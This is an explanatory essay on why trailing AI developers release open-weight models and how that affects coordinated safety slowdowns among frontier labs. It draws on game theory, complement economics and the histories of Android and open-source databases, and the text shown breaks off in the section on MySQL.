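# Commoditizing the AI frontier: why trailing developers give models away, and what it does to safety coordination

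## What does commoditizing the frontier mean, and why would it matter for safety?

Commoditizing a product means making it so cheap and interchangeable that nobody earns much by selling it. A trailing AI developer can try to commoditize the frontier, the most capable AI models at a given time, by letting anyone download its own model for free. The leading developers then can't charge as much for models that are only slightly better. Those leaders have begun to argue that they may need to slow down together for safety, and it is unclear whether free models make that easier or harder.

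By July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3, which is free to download, had recently approached the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Nvidia, Meta and many other companies defended open release in a letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Four days later, 1,134 employees of leading developers asked the US government to help create the means of slowing AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI backed both the letter and the employees' request. The two positions may be compatible, since a company can want both cheap models and careful development. But a free model close to the frontier also changes what a cautious developer could lose by waiting.

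### Open weights, gaps and commodities

A trained AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access to the model's answers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Such a model is less open than open-source software, whose programmers publish the human-readable code from which others can rebuild the whole program. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, describes open weights as available for use, inspection and further training without the full training code or dataset. Users can therefore modify the model but can't rebuild it from scratch.

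The comparison fails in one way that matters for safety, because anyone can copy a downloaded model without limit and the developer cannot take it back. Microsoft and its co-signatories conceded that developers cannot control weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

The leader is the developer with the most capable model, and a laggard is a developer whose best model is less capable. The capability gap (Δ or G in formal models) is how far the laggard trails. Analysts measure it in months or in points on a capability index. The two measures can diverge, because six months covers more capability when the frontier is moving fast. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, estimates that US companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to ABC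 News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Outsiders mostly see the public frontier, which leaves out unreleased models, so the gap they measure may differ from the real one.

The other terms come from economics. Butter and margarine are substitutes because a shopper can use one in place of the other, so cheaper margarine reduces demand for butter. Printers and ink are complements because people use them together, so cheaper printers increase demand for ink. An open-weight model is a substitute for a closed model and a complement to the chips that run it. Table salt is a commodity because buyers hardly care who made it and its price stays close to the cost of production.

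A free model can push down the leader's prices without matching the leader's quality. Suppose a piece of work is worth $10 to a customer when the leader's model does it and $8 when a free model does it, and both models cost the same to run. The customer will then pay the leader at most $2 above the running cost. This premium shrinks as the capability gap closes.

### Three ways of limiting risk together

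Safety coordination is any arrangement in which rival developers act together to limit risk, such as a voluntary slowdown, a shared safety standard or a verified agreement.

In a voluntary slowdown, developers choose to pace, which means holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can match, instead of racing, which means developing at full speed. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Anthropic took this step alone, whereas in full coordination a developer holds back on the understanding that others will too.

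A safety standard is a minimum of testing and safeguards that every developer above some capability level must meet. The nearest thing among American companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The maker of Kimi K3 is not a signatory. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it independently, and a board committee oversees all three. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work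 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

A verified agreement also gives each party ways to check that the others are keeping their word. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union sent inspectors to each other's sites to confirm that the weapons were gone. AI so far has some of the parts of such an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators on these terms. That makes one company's promises easier to check, but an agreement between rivals would need evaluators inside all of them, and every party would have to trust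 the evaluators' findings.

### Racing and pacing as a game

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A player's best response is the choice that gives that player the best result, given what the other players do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player is making a best response to the others, so no player can do better by changing only their own choice.

Suppose two evenly matched developers, A and B, can each race or pace. The prize, which is what a developer gains by finishing first rather than second, is worth 10. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of the prize, worth 5 on average. If only one races, it wins. Racing also raises the risk of an accident that harms both developers, which lowers each one's expected payoff by 4 if one races and by 6 if both do. These numbers are invented. Each cell in the table gives A's payoff and then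 B's.

| Prize worth 10 | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 5, 5 | −4, 6 |
| **A races** | 6, −4 | −1, −1 |

If B paces, A gets 5 by pacing and 6 by racing. If B races, A gets −4 by pacing and −1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same holds for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race and get −1, although both could have had 5 by pacing. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the name to AI, where everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat.

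Now let the prize be worth 6 and leave everything else as it was.

| Prize worth 6 | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | −4, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −4 | −3, −3 |

If B paces, A now does best to pace too, getting 3 rather than 2. If B races, A still does best to race, getting −3 rather than −4. There are two equilibria, one in which both pace and one in which both race. Game theorists call this an assurance game or stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each will wait for the stag if confident that the other is waiting too. With these payoffs, A does at least as well by pacing as by racing if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to pace.

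How much verification can achieve depends heavily on which game the developers are in. In the assurance game, good evidence that a rival is pacing is enough reason for a developer to pace too. In the prisoner's dilemma, that evidence isn't enough by itself, because racing is the best response even to a rival that paces, so a deal needs a penalty for breaking it. With the costs assumed here, developers face the prisoner's dilemma when the prize is above 8 and the assurance game when it is between 4 and 8. Below 4, each developer does best by pacing, whatever the other does.

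Repeated play can supply the penalty. Each generation of models is one round, and *w* is the chance that another round follows. Suppose each developer paces until its rival races, and then races in every later round. With the prize at 10, a developer that keeps pacing expects 5 + 5*w* + 5*w*² and so on, or 5/(1 − *w*). One that races first gets 6 in that round and −1 in every later round, for an expected total of 6 − *w*/(1 − *w*). Pacing is at least as good if *w* is 1/7 or more. This low threshold assumes that the rival notices at once. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the developer that races first gets 6 twice, and the threshold rises to about 0.38. If developers believe that the next generation could settle the contest permanently, for instance by building its own successors, then *w* is close to zero and the threat of later punishment doesn't deter them from racing.

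### Two opposed intuitions

Many people's first thought is that AI developers with close rivals cannot be cautious without falling behind. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's version of this argument, that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead" US companies hold over authoritarian states. If US companies slow by more than that lead, he argues, Chinese projects that do not pace will pull ahead. On this view, the lead is the time available for safety work. Amodei estimates it at six to twelve months, so Anthropic's six-week delay uses roughly a ninth to a quarter of it.

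The toy game supports his point. Suppose the prize is again 10, and A is so far ahead that it finishes first even if it paces while B races. If B paces, A now gets 10 by pacing and 6 by racing. If B races, A gets 6 by pacing and 4 by racing. A therefore paces in both cases. Without the lead, A is back in the prisoner's dilemma.

But a lead only gives a developer time to be cautious, and the developer may prefer to use that time to go even faster. Amodei acknowledges a related tension in his own position, writing in his second essay that the leading company has the most power to pull others towards good practice, but that being in the lead also accelerates the field. He also has a commercial interest, since free models compete with what Anthropic sells. He has granted that a ban on open-weight models would shield the company from competition, but Axios reported that he insisted this was never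 his goal and that he does not want a ban.

The contrary intuition rests on two ideas. The first is that equals bargain more easily. When one developer is ahead, a limit that freezes everyone's position keeps the laggard in second place, while a limit that lets the laggard catch up takes away the leader's advantage. Between equals, the same limit requires each side to give up about the same amount. The second idea is that developers have less reason to race for a product that sells cheaply. In the tables above, cutting the prize from 10 to 6 turned a dilemma into a game in which trust is enough for cooperation.

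The companies behind the open-weights letter supply part of the premise for this second strand by arguing that open weights spur competition and lower costs. Their safety argument is that more outsiders can examine an open model and find its flaws. They do not claim that low prices would calm a race, and there is reason to doubt that low prices would do so on their own. Amodei's stated worry about slowing too far is national security, and chatbot prices have little bearing on that.

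### The gap and the prize

These intuitions can both be right, because they concern different quantities. In a running race, the gap is the distance between the first two runners, and the prize is how much more money the winner gets than the runner-up. A race can be close whether the prize is small or large.

When a laggard publishes its model's weights, price and access change immediately, because customers get a free substitute and every other developer gets a model to build on. The capability gap between the laggard and the leader does not change at first, because publishing a model does not improve it. The gap could later narrow if outsiders improve the model and the laggard learns from them, or if the leader loses revenue that would have funded research. It could also widen if the laggard gave up income it needed to catch up.

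A free model can lower prices and still increase the prize for winning, because it can hurt the runner-up more than the leader. The prize is the difference between finishing first and finishing second. Suppose the leader earns 12 and a second closed developer earns 4, so the prize is 8. A third developer then releases a free model as good as the runner-up's. If the leader's earnings fall to 9 and the runner-up's to zero, the prize rises to 9 even though both earn less. If the free model is instead nearly as good as the leader's, the leader's earnings might fall to 3 while the runner-up still earns nothing, and the prize falls to 3. The commercial part of the prize therefore depends on how far the free model trails the leader's. The military and political part may not, because a government that wants the strongest model for its armed forces has the same reason to want it when the second-best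 is free.

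## Why would a company give away what its rivals sell?

A company that gives one product away usually earns its money from another. Economists worked out why this can make sense long before software existed, starting with a problem about metals.

### Copper, zinc and brass

In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), the French mathematician Augustin Cournot imagined that copper and zinc were used only to make brass, that each metal had a single owner, and that production cost nothing. Each owner sets the price that earns it the most, taking the other's price as given. Cournot proved that brass then costs more than it would if one firm owned both metals, because neither owner considers how its own high price reduces the other's sales. A merger between firms selling complements, such as copper and zinc here, therefore helps buyers, whereas a merger between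 firms selling the same product hurts buyers by ending the competition that pushes its price down. Merger guidelines now call the merged firm's reason to cut its prices the Cournot effect, as the *Introduction to Chapters VII and IX of Augustin Cournot* explains.

The same reasoning applies to an application, A, and an AI model, M, that customers always use together. Suppose that costs are zero and that the number of units customers buy is

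Q = 12 − *p*A − *p*M

where *p*A and *p*M are the two prices. A's seller earns *p*A × (12 − *p*A − *p*M). For any given price of M, this is largest when *p*A is half of 12 − *p*M. M's seller follows the same rule with the letters swapped, and both rules hold at once only when each firm charges 4. Customers then pay 8 in total and buy 4 units, and each firm earns 16.

If M becomes free, A's seller charges 6, sells 6 units and earns 36. A single firm that owned both products would also charge 6 in total and earn 36, so a free model is worth as much to A's seller as owning the only model. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay, also rises, from 8 to 18.

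A's seller would therefore pay up to 20 to make M free. It could buy out M's owner, who would lose 16, for a price between 16 and 20, and both would gain. It could get the same result without the owner's consent if it can build an equally good substitute for less than 20 and give that away, in which case M's owner gets nothing. A partial cut in the price of M also helps A's seller. Its best profit is (12 − *p*M)²/4, so if outside competition cuts the price of M from 4 to 3, its profit rises from 16 to 20.25.

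### From metals to software

Carl Shapiro and the Google economist Hal Varian discussed the strategy at length in *Information Rules* (1999). Its best-known statement is "commoditize your complements", the advice that Joel Spolsky, a programmer and former Microsoft product manager, gave companies in his Joel on Software essay *Strategy Letter V* (2002).

IBM used the strategy and then suffered from it. When it designed its personal computer, it published how the parts fitted together so that other firms could make memory cards, printers and hard drives for it. Cheap add-ins increased demand for IBM's computers. But Microsoft had been careful not to give IBM an exclusive licence to its operating system, and it sold the same system to the companies that cloned IBM's machine. Computers became cheap and barely profitable to make, and Microsoft sold an operating system for nearly all of them.

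Spolsky used the same principle to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write free software. IBM, for example, was becoming a consulting business, and customers who spend less on software have more to spend on consultants. IBM reportedly spent more than $1 billion on open-source projects in 2001 alone (Lerner and Tirole, 2004, *The Economics of Technology Sharing*).

The essayist Gwern generalised the idea in *Laws of Tech*. A smartphone needs a radio, chips, an operating system, applications and websites. Because each layer is necessary and none is enough by itself, the technology doesn't determine how the makers should divide what the customer pays. A company can try to own every layer, which is expensive and may attract antitrust regulators. Or it can dominate one layer and encourage so much competition in the others that no company in them can demand a large share. On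 this account, a company may fund a free product as a kind of insurance against a supplier gaining power over it, even if the product does little for its sales today.

Both essays reason backwards from cases, which is a weakness because nearly every product has some complement, so an observer can find a motive of this kind behind almost any giveaway. Spolsky admitted that when Netscape published the code of its web browser in 1998, its managers may simply have gone along with what their programmers wanted, and the strategy may have been a coincidence. Testing the argument requires a rule for when a company should keep its product closed.

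### Why the laggard has less to lose

Suppose that every buyer values the leader's model at 10 and the laggard's at 7, and that serving customers costs nothing. The leader can win every customer by charging just under 3 more than the laggard does. If the laggard cuts its price to win them back, the leader can cut its own price too, and this continues until the laggard's price reaches zero. The leader then keeps the whole market at a margin of about 3, the gap in quality, just as it would against a free model. The laggard earns nothing from a model worth 7 to each buyer, so it loses no income by giving it away.

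Taken literally, this example also implies that publication does the leader no harm, because price competition has already done whatever harm publication would do. But in real markets some buyers care about quality more than others, so a laggard can charge a little to those who care less. *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006), a study of Windows and its free rival Linux, uses a demand curve that allows for this. Customers' valuations of the better product are spread evenly from zero to its full value, and each customer values the worse product at the same fixed fraction of what they think the better one is worth. With full values of 10 and 7, a single round of price-setting gives these results, with earnings averaged over all potential customers.

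| | Leader's price | Laggard's price | Leader's earnings | Laggard's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No rival** | 5.00 | none | 2.50 | none |
| **Laggard sells its model** | 1.82 | 0.64 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| **Laggard gives its model away** | 1.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The laggard loses only 0.19 by giving its model away, while the leader loses 0.35. Most of the fall in the leader's earnings, from 2.50 to 1.10, comes from having a decent rival at all rather than from publication.

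Publishing a model also commits the company to keeping it free, whereas a company that merely offers free access can start charging later. Lerner and Tirole noted that releasing code may reassure users that the company will never withdraw the product. Other firms can also run a published model, including for customers who wouldn't trust the laggard with their data. If such reassurance raises the value buyers place on the laggard's model from 7 to 8, the leader's margin in the simple example falls from 3 to 2, even though the laggard's model hasn't improved.

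### The release condition

Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (2002) that giving a product away pays if it raises the company's profit on a complementary product by more than the profit it would have made from the product itself. They thought the temptation was strongest for a company that is too small to compete in the product's market, or that lags behind the leader and is close to being driven out. Their 2004 paper adds that when customers find it hard to switch, or prefer what most others use, even the second-best product may have a tiny market share, so its owner loses very little by giving it away.

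For AI it helps to write out two more terms. Releasing a model pays if

*C* + *B* > *S* + *H*

*C* is the gain on complements. *B* is any other benefit, such as improvements by outsiders, easier recruitment or damage to a competitor. *S* is the sales profit the company gives up, and *H* is the harm from helping its rivals, who can study and build on what it releases.

*C* is easy to overstate because each term compares releasing the model with keeping it closed. If several good free models already exist, one more will hardly change what customers pay for models, and so will hardly increase demand for anything else. *B* can also be smaller than expected. In the first year after Netscape released its browser code, outside developers made only about two dozen contributions. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* attributes this mainly to how interwoven the code was, which made it hard for a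 newcomer to work on one part alone. Open-weight models may have a similar problem because outsiders can't rebuild them from scratch.

A laggard can lose less in sales by releasing its model as it catches up with the leader. In the market described by the table, a laggard whose model is worth 7 gives up 0.19 by releasing it. If the model improves to 9 while the leader's stays at 10, the laggard gives up only 0.09, because two nearly identical products compete away each other's profits. In the simpler market where all buyers are alike, release stops paying only after the laggard has overtaken the leader. Suppose that *C* + *B* − *H* is worth 1 per customer. With a model worth 10.5, the former laggard could charge 0.5, so release still pays. At 11 it could charge 1, and the two options are equal. Above 11, it earns more by keeping the model closed.

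The reversal could come earlier for two reasons. First, a model near the frontier may save rivals months of work, while a weak one is of little use to them, so *H* probably rises as the gap closes. Second, a developer with loyal customers, or with a model that is unusually good at one kind of work, can charge for its model before it takes the lead, which makes *S* larger. The theory therefore predicts that companies will release models while they are behind and become more reluctant around the time they catch up, and that those without a valuable complement will stop releasing them first.

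A company can change its mind about giving a product away. In Gwern's account, Wizards of the Coast, which owns Dungeons & Dragons, opened the game's core rules to other publishers in 2000. The executive behind the plan argued that a shared system would beat rival games and sell more of the company's expensive rulebooks. Two decades later the game was thriving, and in November 2022 the company tried to impose a new licence. It backed down after a group of publishers led by Paizo announced their own licence and said they would defend the old one in court. An AI developer that changed its mind could keep its next model closed, and the licences on its earlier models would not entitle users to the new one.

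### What the formal models add

The example of the application and the model is a special case of the analysis in *Two-Sided Competition of Proprietary vs. Open Source Technology Platforms* (Economides and Katsamakas, 2006), which covers a platform, such as an operating system, and the applications that run on it. The paper assumes that demand falls linearly as prices rise and that production costs nothing. An open platform charges neither users nor application makers, but each user bears a cost, *c*, of installing it and learning to use it.

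With the numbers used earlier, the application's seller earns (12 − *c*)²/4, which is 36 if adopting the free model costs nothing but only 16 if it costs 4. A free model that costs 4 to adopt is no better for the seller than a rival's model priced at 4. Economides and Katsamakas found that when *c* is large, the seller can gain by paying people to adopt the free platform, including people who never buy the application. For an open-weight model, *c* would include the extra engineering needed to run it safely and reliably. This may explain why a company that wants its free model to spread would also pay for tools and support.

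They also found that one application maker on a free platform can earn more than a separate platform owner and application maker earn together. In the worked example it earns 36, against their combined 32. But a company that owns both the platform and the application avoids the problem that Cournot identified, because it sets one price for the whole. When such a company competes with a free platform and its applications, it wins the larger market share and the larger profit if the two systems would be equally popular at zero prices and the free one costs anything to adopt. The free system does much better against two separate companies, because each adds its own margin. With equal demand and systems that barely compete, it outsells them unless adoption costs more than a third of the highest price that any user would pay. The leading AI developers sell chatbots and coding tools as well as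 access to their models, so they look more like the company that owns both products and should be harder to undercut.

Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat modelled the contest over time. One seller always charges zero, and the other, which starts with the better product, sets prices to maximise its long-run profit. Each period, a new group of users chooses whichever product is the better deal at the time. Both products improve as more people use them, but the free one improves more per user because its users can fix its faults themselves.

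The paid product stays in the market and stays ahead of the free one, however quickly the free one improves. Its owner charges less than would maximise current profit, which keeps users and so preserves the lead. An owner that considered only current profit would lose the market. The leader still earns less than it would as a monopolist.

This result has exceptions, and they look more important for AI than for Windows:

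- **A lead that fades quickly.** If past use soon stops adding to a product's value, the leader can be forced out even if it charges nothing. Developers replace AI models far more often than Microsoft replaced Windows.
- **Buyers committed to the free product.** If enough customers choose it whatever the price, and it learns fast enough, the leader eventually has to leave. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat had government purchasing policies in mind, and some governments may want models that they can run without depending on a foreign company.
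- **Recurring development costs.** The basic model leaves these out. Adding a fixed cost in every period makes the leader more likely to quit, and each new frontier model requires another expensive round of training.

Another reason for caution is that the paid product in this model keeps its lead because use improves it. If the quality of AI models depends mostly on computing power and research, a low price today doesn't protect the leader's position in the same way, and may weaken it by leaving less money for training.

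A free rival does not always make society better off. It lowers the leader's price and serves people who would otherwise go without. But it also splits users and outside developers between two products, which can make the leader's product less useful. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat showed that the total benefit may fall as a result. Lerner and Tirole described a growth model by Saint-Paul in which free contributions add directly to growth but also reduce the profits that motivate commercial innovators. Unless the commercial sector is quite profitable, the second effect is larger and growth slows.

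### Who pays for a good that everyone can use?

The gain of 20 in the first example went to a seller with no competitors. Suppose instead that two firms share the market for A equally, so that each would gain 10 from a free model. If the model costs 15 to build, their combined gain exceeds the cost but neither firm's own gain does, and each would prefer that the other pay. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* concludes that companies' subsidies to free software should stay limited unless the beneficiaries organise a consortium.

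Gwern quotes the programmer Eric Raymond's account of how companies that could not match Microsoft individually shared the cost of Apache, a free web server, and each got a better server than Microsoft's for less money. A single firm may also fund free software if the alternative is bad enough. In the 1980s the computer maker DEC funded the X Window System, free software for displaying graphics, because it feared that its competitor Sun would establish its own standard. DEC accepted that all its rivals could use X too, since this moved the competition to hardware, where DEC was strong.

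Free-riding is also a smaller problem when a company publishes a model it has already built for its own products than when it trains one to give away. The 15 is spent whether or not the company publishes, so only lost sales and help to rivals count against release. The problem returns with the next model, when the company must decide whether its own products alone justify the cost.

Another problem arises if the complement is itself a commodity. Suppose many firms sell A at cost, which here is zero. If M's owner has no competitor, it charges 6 and earns 36. If M becomes free, customers buy 12 units and their surplus rises from 18 to 72, but A's sellers earn nothing before or after, so none of them has a reason to fund a free model. Spolsky accused Sun of ignoring this. Sun sold hardware and gave away software to help sell it, but it also promoted Java, a programming language designed to let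 the same program run on any machine. That made hardware more interchangeable too, and left Sun with no layer where it could earn a profit.

The result changes when A is scarce, as chips are during a shortage. Suppose only 4 units of A are available, and A and M each sell for 4. If M becomes free, buyers bid the price of A up to 8, even if many small firms sell it. Customers still pay 8 in total for the same 4 units, so all the benefit goes to the owners of A. Cournot derived the general result that when one component becomes cheaper to make, the price of the other rises if its supply is limited. Free models could therefore benefit the owners of scarce chips more than the people who use AI, at least until the supply of chips catches up.

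### When a free product does not discipline the leader

A company with strong reasons to release a model may still not hurt the leader much. The leader's margin depends on how much more customers value its product than the free one, so improving the free one reduces that margin only if the leader doesn't improve its own by as much. If the value of the leader's product rises from 10 to 20 and the value of the free one from 7 to 17, customers are much better off, but the leader still charges 3.

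The leader can charge more if switching is difficult. If moving to the free model takes time and trouble that a customer values at 2, the leader can charge that customer 5 instead of 3. Spolsky observed that Microsoft Office had not become a commodity even though a free alternative existed, because tiny differences between programs annoy people who are used to one of them. Switching between AI models may be easier, since many applications just send text to a model and receive text back. But a company that has tested its product with one model will have to test it again with another.

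An average gap can also mislead, because the leader's advantage may vary widely between tasks. Suppose the leader's model is worth 10 for any job, while the free model is worth 9 for routine work and 2 for difficult work. A leader that can price the two separately will charge 1 for routine work and 8 for difficult work. If most of its income comes from difficult work, the free model could take over nearly all routine use and barely affect the leader's profits. Download counts, or open models' share of tasks, would then greatly exaggerate the pressure on the leader.

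At the other extreme, the pressure may be too strong for the leader to survive. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat cite a model by Bitzer in which greater similarity between the free and commercial products makes it more likely that prices fall below the commercial developer's average costs and that the developer abandons development. Suppose a leader has 100 identical customers and its next AI model will cost 200 to develop. With a gap of 3, it earns 300 and can pay for the new model, but with a gap of 1 it earns only 100 and would have to borrow the rest from investors. It is not obvious whether they should lend it, because the new model would also widen the gap again.

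## What happened when companies gave away operating systems and databases?

Google has given away Android, its phone operating system, since 2008. Several companies have done the same with databases, the programs that store and retrieve an organisation's records. The cases differ in whether the company led or trailed its market, who kept the profits, and whether common rules on compatibility and security survived once anyone could change the product. AI safety standards would also be common rules, so whether such rules survived matters here as much as who profited.

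### Why Google feared a gatekeeper

Google earns most of its income from search advertising, but whoever controls the device people search on can choose another search engine or charge Google for access. In its annual report for 2004, Google warned investors that more people were going online without a personal computer and might not adopt its search engine on their new devices (an exhibit from a later lawsuit, on file at the US Supreme Court, 2020). In 2005 Google bought the company that was developing Android.

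Google's executives sometimes named different gatekeepers. Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive when it bought Android, testified in 2012 that Google had wanted a platform free of licensing restrictions and a way to fight Microsoft (9to5Google). In 2016 he described the pressure that Apple's first iPhone had put on Google in 2007 (Preimesberger, 2016, *Schmidt*). Andy Rubin, Android's creator, warned a colleague of a future with only "one man, one company, one device, one carrier" to choose from (eWeek). James Gosling, who created Java at Sun, also remembered Android as a defence against Apple more than a new source of revenue (Weintraub, 2010, *Android less about money, more about iPhone disruption*). Gosling had little reason to flatter Google, because Sun had a grievance against it.

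Google was far behind in phones. Nokia's Symbian ran on about half of the smartphones sold in 2008, the year the first Android phone appeared. Google had no phone software sales to lose and a very profitable complement in search, which is close to the ideal case for giving a product away. Schmidt told investors in October 2010 that people with Android phones searched twice as much as others, and that Google shared the revenue from those searches only with the phone operator. He called Android "hugely profitable" on that basis alone. A lawyer for Oracle, a software company that was suing Google, later put Android's total revenue at $31 billion and its profit at $22 billion, according to Android Authority (2016). Oracle had an interest in a large number, but Google objected that the figures came from its confidential accounts, which makes them more credible.

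The plan discouraged rivals before Android was on sale. In an October 2006 email, also in the US Supreme Court file, Rich Miner of the Android team argued for an early announcement because other systems would otherwise have a better chance of catching on. He thought SavaJe, which had its own phone software, would probably have raised more money if Google had not been working on Android. Oracle later considered making a smartphone and decided against it. Its founder, Larry Ellison, testified that Android got stronger with every day of delay.

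### Open code and a closed app store

Google publishes the source code of each new version of Android, and anyone may download it, change it and develop a separate version, called a fork. But the published code covers only a phone's basic features, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018). Google kept its own apps and services closed, including its app store, the Play Store. Manufacturers told the Commission they could not do without the Play Store, which supplied more than 90% of the apps that Android users downloaded.

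To put the Play Store on a phone, a manufacturer had to sign contracts with Google. One required it to install Google's search app and Chrome browser too. Another barred it from selling any device with a fork that Google had not approved. Google also paid some manufacturers and phone operators a share of its advertising revenue if they installed no competing search service. Schmidt told investors in 2010 that Google used contracts around its store to keep Android from splitting into incompatible versions.

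Amazon ran into these terms when it built its own fork, Fire OS. Six of the largest phone makers refused to produce devices for it and told Amazon that doing so would clearly breach their contracts with Google, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026). Fire OS also lacked the Play Store, so the contracts may not have been the only reason it failed. Meanwhile, Google was developing the closed parts of Android faster than the published code, and apps written for the closed parts did not work properly without them. Anyone could copy the published code, but the copy therefore lost value over time.

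By July 2018 about 80% of smart mobile devices in Europe and worldwide ran Android. Outside China, Android had more than 95% of the market for systems that manufacturers could license. The European Commission found that in 2016 more than 95% of searches on Android devices went through Google, compared with less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. Some of that difference may reflect who bought Windows phones, but Google did not convince the courts that users' preferences or the quality of its services explained all of it.

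The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in July 2018. In 2022 the EU's General Court struck out the finding on revenue sharing and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. On 2 July 2026 the EU's highest court dismissed Google's last appeal, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026).

The courts accepted that Google could require devices carrying its apps to meet a compatibility standard. It broke the law by also stopping the manufacturers of those devices from selling other devices with incompatible forks. Google argued that it needed to keep others from profiting freely from its technology, but the General Court answered that their doing so followed from Google's own choice to publish the code.

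Google now relies more on payments. In Britain it charges manufacturers a fee for each device that carries the Play Store and pays them for featuring its search app and browser prominently. In 2024 the five companies behind about three-quarters of British Android phones each recovered at least the full fee and also received a share of revenue, according to the UK government's *Overview of Google's agreements with OEMs and MNOs*, so Google is in effect paying manufacturers to use a free operating system. Regulators have meanwhile turned to Android's closed parts. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must give competing AI services access to 11 Android features.

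### Who lost money to Android

Android hurt companies that sold phone software more than it hurt Apple. Microsoft charged manufacturers for its phone system until 2014, when it made Windows free for devices with small screens, and it later abandoned phones. Oracle, which had acquired Java when it bought Sun, also lost income. Its chief executive, Safra Catz, told a jury that Samsung had cut its annual payments for Java from about $40 million to about $1 million, and that Oracle had to offer Amazon a 97.5% discount to get Java into a new e-reader (Fortune, *Oracle Says It Considered Developing Its Own Phone Before Google Suit*, 2016). Catz was asking for damages and presumably chose the worst examples, but they show that a free product can push a rival's price close to zero.

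Apple sells the phone and its software together and does not depend on licence fees. The investment bank Canaccord Genuity estimated that Apple made 92% of the operating profits of the eight leading smartphone makers in early 2015. Most makers of Android phones earned little because they competed to sell similar devices. This pattern matches the economic models in the previous section, which predict that a free platform does much less damage to a company that owns both complements.

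Even with Android, Google relied on Apple to reach iPhone users, and paid it about $20 billion in 2022 to remain the default search engine in Apple's browser. It might have paid more without Android, since it would have had no other large route to phone users. Android's value as insurance is hard to measure, unlike its advertising income, because nobody can observe what Google would have paid without it.

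### Late security updates

Google's contracts kept Android phones compatible enough to run the same apps, but at first did much less to keep them secure. When Google fixes a flaw, the phone's manufacturer usually has to adapt the fix to its own version of Android, test it and send it out. Chip makers and mobile operators may also have work to do before the fix reaches users.

Thomas, Beresford and Rice measured the result in *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem* (2015), using data from more than 20,000 devices. They compared the software on each device with the dates when 11 critical flaws became known and fixes became available. On average over the four years they studied, 87.7% of devices were vulnerable to at least one of the flaws. A typical device received little more than one update a year. They concluded that manufacturers were the main bottleneck for updates, although some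 did much better than others.

Manufacturers had little reason to hurry. They earn money when someone buys a new phone, while a patch for an old one costs money and most buyers never notice it. Android is also built on Linux, and an update can require rewriting drivers, the programs that operate particular pieces of hardware, for each model of chip. Joel on Software had objected in 2002 to a Linux programmer's claim that changes which break existing drivers cost nothing because the code is free, since someone has to spend time rewriting them.

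A manufacturer can also claim to have met a standard when it hasn't. In 2018 the German firm Security Research Labs reported tests of the software on about 1,200 phones. Some manufacturers had told users their phones were up to date when several patches were missing. Users could not easily tell, because the phone displayed whatever date the manufacturer had entered.

Android was hard to update not only because it had many manufacturers, but because each one controlled a modified version. Microsoft has long sent Windows updates directly to computers from hundreds of makers, because those makers do not alter Windows. Google responded by redesigning Android so that manufacturers could update it with less work, and by moving some functions into apps that it updates itself. It also added an update requirement to its contracts. According to a copy The Verge obtained in 2018, makers of popular devices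 had to provide security updates for at least two years, with at least four in the first year. Google could demand this because manufacturers still needed its apps, and it could not have enforced the rule through the free code alone.

### MySQL and PostgreSQL

The Swedish company behind MySQL, a database that became popular with websites, let anyone use it under the GPL, a licence that requires people who distribute modified versions to publish their changes. The company earned money from support and from customers who wanted to build MySQL into closed products. It was far behind Oracle, the leader in databases for large organisations. Sun bought the company in 2008 for about $1 billion, and in April 2009 Oracle agreed to buy Sun, a deal that would also give it MySQL, its best-known free rival.

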